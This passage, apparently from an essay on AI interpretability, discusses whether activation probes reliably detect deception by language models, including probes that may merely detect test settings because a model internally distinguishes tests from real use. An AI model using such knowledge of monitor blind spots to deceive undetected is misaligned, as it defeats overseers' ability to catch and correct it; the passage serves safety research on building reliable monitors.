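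Defenders can answer that researchers can measure reliability without knowing the cause. The window probe caught 97 percent of attacks in very long inputs although it had trained on none. The averaging probe's failure is also weak evidence about causation, because any direction would have failed if researchers averaged it over 900,000 tokens. The problem is not confined to probes, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged the text rather than the activations, missed 55 percent of the same attacks.

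A component's causal role doesn't guarantee that monitoring it will reliably detect deception either. A model with many directions that encode deception might rely on different ones in different situations, so a monitor on the direction that mattered in the laboratory could miss deception elsewhere. A component can also keep its causal role but be active for many other reasons, as unit B was in the French example.

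The defenders have a stronger case when researchers can produce the new conditions in advance. Kramár and colleagues could build long inputs, see which probes failed and choose another design. The critics' worry is more serious for unprompted deception in real use, because researchers have few confirmed cases and must rely on tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. A probe trained on deceptive examples from tests and honest examples from ordinary conversations could therefore succeed by detecting tests. It would have an excellent detection rate on further tests but might miss deception in real use.

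Taking the honest examples from tests as well would remove this shortcut. Researchers who already have a trained probe can check whether it relies on the shortcut. They replay honest test transcripts while suppressing the representation of being tested at an earlier layer, and replay honest ordinary conversations while amplifying it. If the probe's score falls in the tests and rises in the conversations, the probe is responding at least partly to that representation. Researchers can learn from this causal experiment that a marker is unreliable without establishing what the marker does in the model.
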